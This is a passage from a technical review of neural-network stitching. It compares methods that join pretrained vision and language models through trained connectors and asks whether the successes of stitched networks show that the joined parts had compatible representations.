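Moving such a set of networks to a new task makes the interference worse. In *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) stitched the small and large versions of DeiT III and trained them to label every pixel in photographs from the ADE20K dataset. They measured performance by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. With the original method, the small version scored 40.4 inside the set, against 45.5 when they trained it alone.

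They made three changes. They let a hybrid start in one model, pass through blocks of the other and return, which increased the number of networks from 13 to 134. Random sampling would then almost never select a base model, so at each training step they first picked a computing budget and then a network that fitted it. They also froze the least-squares matrix of each connector and trained only a low-rank update to it. Adding the changes one at a time raised the small base model's score to 42.8, then 43.7, then 45.6. The final networks scored from 45.6 to 51.4 over a tenfold range of computation, compared with 52.3 for the large model trained alone. Training them took 120 GPU-hours, compared with 249 for training the two models separately.

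Unlike the usual stitching test, which fixes the networks and trains the connector freely, this method lets the connector change only a little, and the networks on either side do most of the adapting. For widths of 384 and 1,024, the connector matrix has 393,216 entries, while a rank-16 update has 22,528 adjustable parameters.

He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation*, froze the base models' original weights and trained low-rank updates to the attention layers and connectors, which all the hybrid (stitched) networks share. They also gave each hybrid its own bias vectors, because the hybrids' gradients for the shared weights can conflict. When two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a small gradient step that helps one hybrid hurts the other. Such conflicts were more common on a new dataset of car photographs than on ImageNet. For three sizes of vision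 transformer, the method trained 4.6 million parameters instead of 124.2 million and took 5.0 GPU-hours instead of 19.3.

Adapting the base models to the new task separately and then stitching them gave poor results, even with four times as many epochs. He et al. think the models had overfitted the small datasets. It may also be easier to make two networks compatible when they adapt together.

They also stitched LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 13B, two language models that were current in 2023, and trained the hybrids on 52,000 instructions. If the quality of the 7B model's answers after ordinary low-rank tuning counts as 100, the 13B model scored 123. The hybrids scored as follows:

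| Hybrid's parameters (billions) | 6.9 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 113 | 114 | 115 | 120 |

He and colleagues describe this as interpolation between the two models. But the smallest hybrid is hardly bigger than the 7B model and already gains 13 points, whereas the next 4.6 billion parameters add only 2. Blocks from the larger model can't easily explain the 13-point gain. The method also trains each hybrid to imitate the largest model, which may account for much of that gain.

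### Joining parts and leaving them alone

Two projects kept the pretrained weights fixed and fitted the connectors to activations. One of them, *StitchNet* (Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues, 2023), used no gradient training. It cut five ImageNet classifiers into 48 fragments and built new networks one fragment at a time. At each joint, it computed the CKA between the activations leaving the unfinished network and those the next fragment normally receives. It multiplied these values along the chain and abandoned any network whose product fell to 0.5 or below. If the CKA is 0.8 at every joint, a network can have three joints ($0.8^3 = 0.512$) but not four.

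The connector is a least-squares map fitted on 32 images and multiplied into the first layer of the next fragment. This produced 89 networks for telling cats from dogs. The best was 95% accurate, ten percentage points better than the best of the original five. Another scored 86% with 3.6 million parameters, while AlexNet scored 70% with 61.1 million.

The ten-point gain is not good evidence that the fragments combine their strengths, because the connectors were fitted only on cats and dogs. Teerapittayanon and colleagues credit the gain to this focus on two classes. The original networks choose among 1,000 classes, of which the researchers counted 5 as cats and 100 as dogs. Where a fully connected layer follows the joint, each picture supplies one row of the least-squares problem, so the connector's output is always a combination of the receiver's activations for the 32 pictures used for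 fitting. This should make an answer such as "sofa" less likely.

All networks with an overall CKA above about 0.9 were accurate, but so were some with low CKA. Csiszárik and colleagues had likewise lowered the CKA at a stitch without losing accuracy. CKA is therefore useful for finding fragments that are likely to fit, but it misses others that would also work.

*Stitching for Neuroevolution* (Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2024) recombines two trained parent networks into new ones, as evolutionary algorithms do. The method pairs layers of the two parents, leaving out any pairing that would make a layer's input depend on its own output, and adds a connector in each direction between paired layers. A switch after each paired layer selects either the layer's own output or the output of the connector from the other parent. The researchers froze the parents and trained all the connectors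 at once, each to reproduce the activations it would replace. Every setting of the switches is then a new network that needs no further training, and the researchers use an evolutionary search to find settings that give high accuracy with little computation.

For one pair of ImageNet networks there were 309 switches. If the search started by choosing each switch's input at random, many of the networks would not work at all, because every connector introduces an error and the errors build up. Starting with each connector switched on with a probability of 2%, or about six in total, worked better than 10% or 50%. Some of the networks the search found were more accurate than their parents and needed less computation. But the last switch can also average the parents' outputs, which usually improves accuracy even if the parents share no compatible layers. An offspring that is more accurate than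 both parents is therefore not by itself evidence that their layers are compatible.

### Compatibility made and compatibility found

The table lists what each project froze and what it trained after joining the parts. For comparison, it includes two projects from 2026 that kept both models frozen: Mai and colleagues' fusion of vision models, and Kotama and colleagues' hybrid of two language models.

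| Work | Parts joined | Frozen after joining | Trained or fitted after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teerapittayanon and colleagues | Fragments of five classifiers | All original weights | Connectors, by least squares |
| Guijt and colleagues | Two parent networks | Both parents | Connectors, on activations |
| Kotama and colleagues | Pythia and RWKV | Both models | Adapter, on activations |
| Mai and colleagues | Two vision foundation models | Both models | Connector, on final features and then labels; classifier |
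| Yang and colleagues, frozen version | Blocks from 30 networks | All blocks | Connectors and classifier, on labels |
| He and colleagues | Several sizes of one model | Original weights | Low-rank updates and biases throughout the hybrids |
| Pan and colleagues, *Stitched ViTs* | Two sizes of one model | Least-squares part of the connectors | Base models, low-rank updates to the connectors |
| Pan and colleagues, *Stitchable Neural Networks* | Three sizes of one model | Nothing | Everything |
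| Yang and colleagues, full version | Blocks from 30 networks | Nothing | Everything |

In the last four rows, training partly creates the compatibility of the finished parts. The toy receiver that computes $h_1 - h_2$ shows how. If the sender's two units are swapped, retraining the receiver's output weights so that it computes $h_2 - h_1$ repairs the hybrid without any connector. But the receiver then gives the wrong sign on its own activations. When one set of weights has to serve both the hybrids and the intact network, training has to compromise, which may explain the small model's five-point drop on ADE20K.

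Balogh and Jelasity remark that the success of networks built from stitched parts "is not necessarily due to some underlying similar representations". They cite He and colleagues, Guijt and colleagues, StitchNet and the two stitchable-network papers. Their evidence concerns connectors trained on labels with a frozen receiver, so it applies most directly to Yang and colleagues' frozen hybrids, which they don't cite there. The remark applies even more strongly to jointly trained networks, because a receiver that keeps training on another network's activations can learn to use them. It fits StitchNet and Guijt and colleagues less well, since both used forms of direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity themselves recommend.

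The strongest evidence that the parts' representations were already compatible comes from the frozen hybrids. Yang and colleagues' largest hybrid classified images into 1,000 classes with 98.4% of its weights frozen, although its blocks came from both convolutional networks and transformers. It was 4.5 points less accurate than the best similar network trained from scratch. Mai and colleagues' hybrids also support compatibility, since they mostly beat their self-stitched controls. Kotama and colleagues' hybrid supports it on instructions but not on Wikipedia text.

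Supporters can also point out that pretrained parts need little further training. Yang and colleagues found that their chosen architectures did much worse when trained from scratch, and the stitchable DeiT networks needed only 50 epochs. These results show that pretrained blocks are a good starting point, but not that they fit together. A block that detects useful features can speed up training even if the next block can't use them at first. One test would be to repeat the joint training after scrambling the coordinates at each joint with a random invertible matrix and starting the connectors from random values. The blocks would keep their features, but the connectors would lose the benefit of the least-squares fit. If accuracy recovered just as quickly, the initial fit between the blocks would have contributed little to the fast training.
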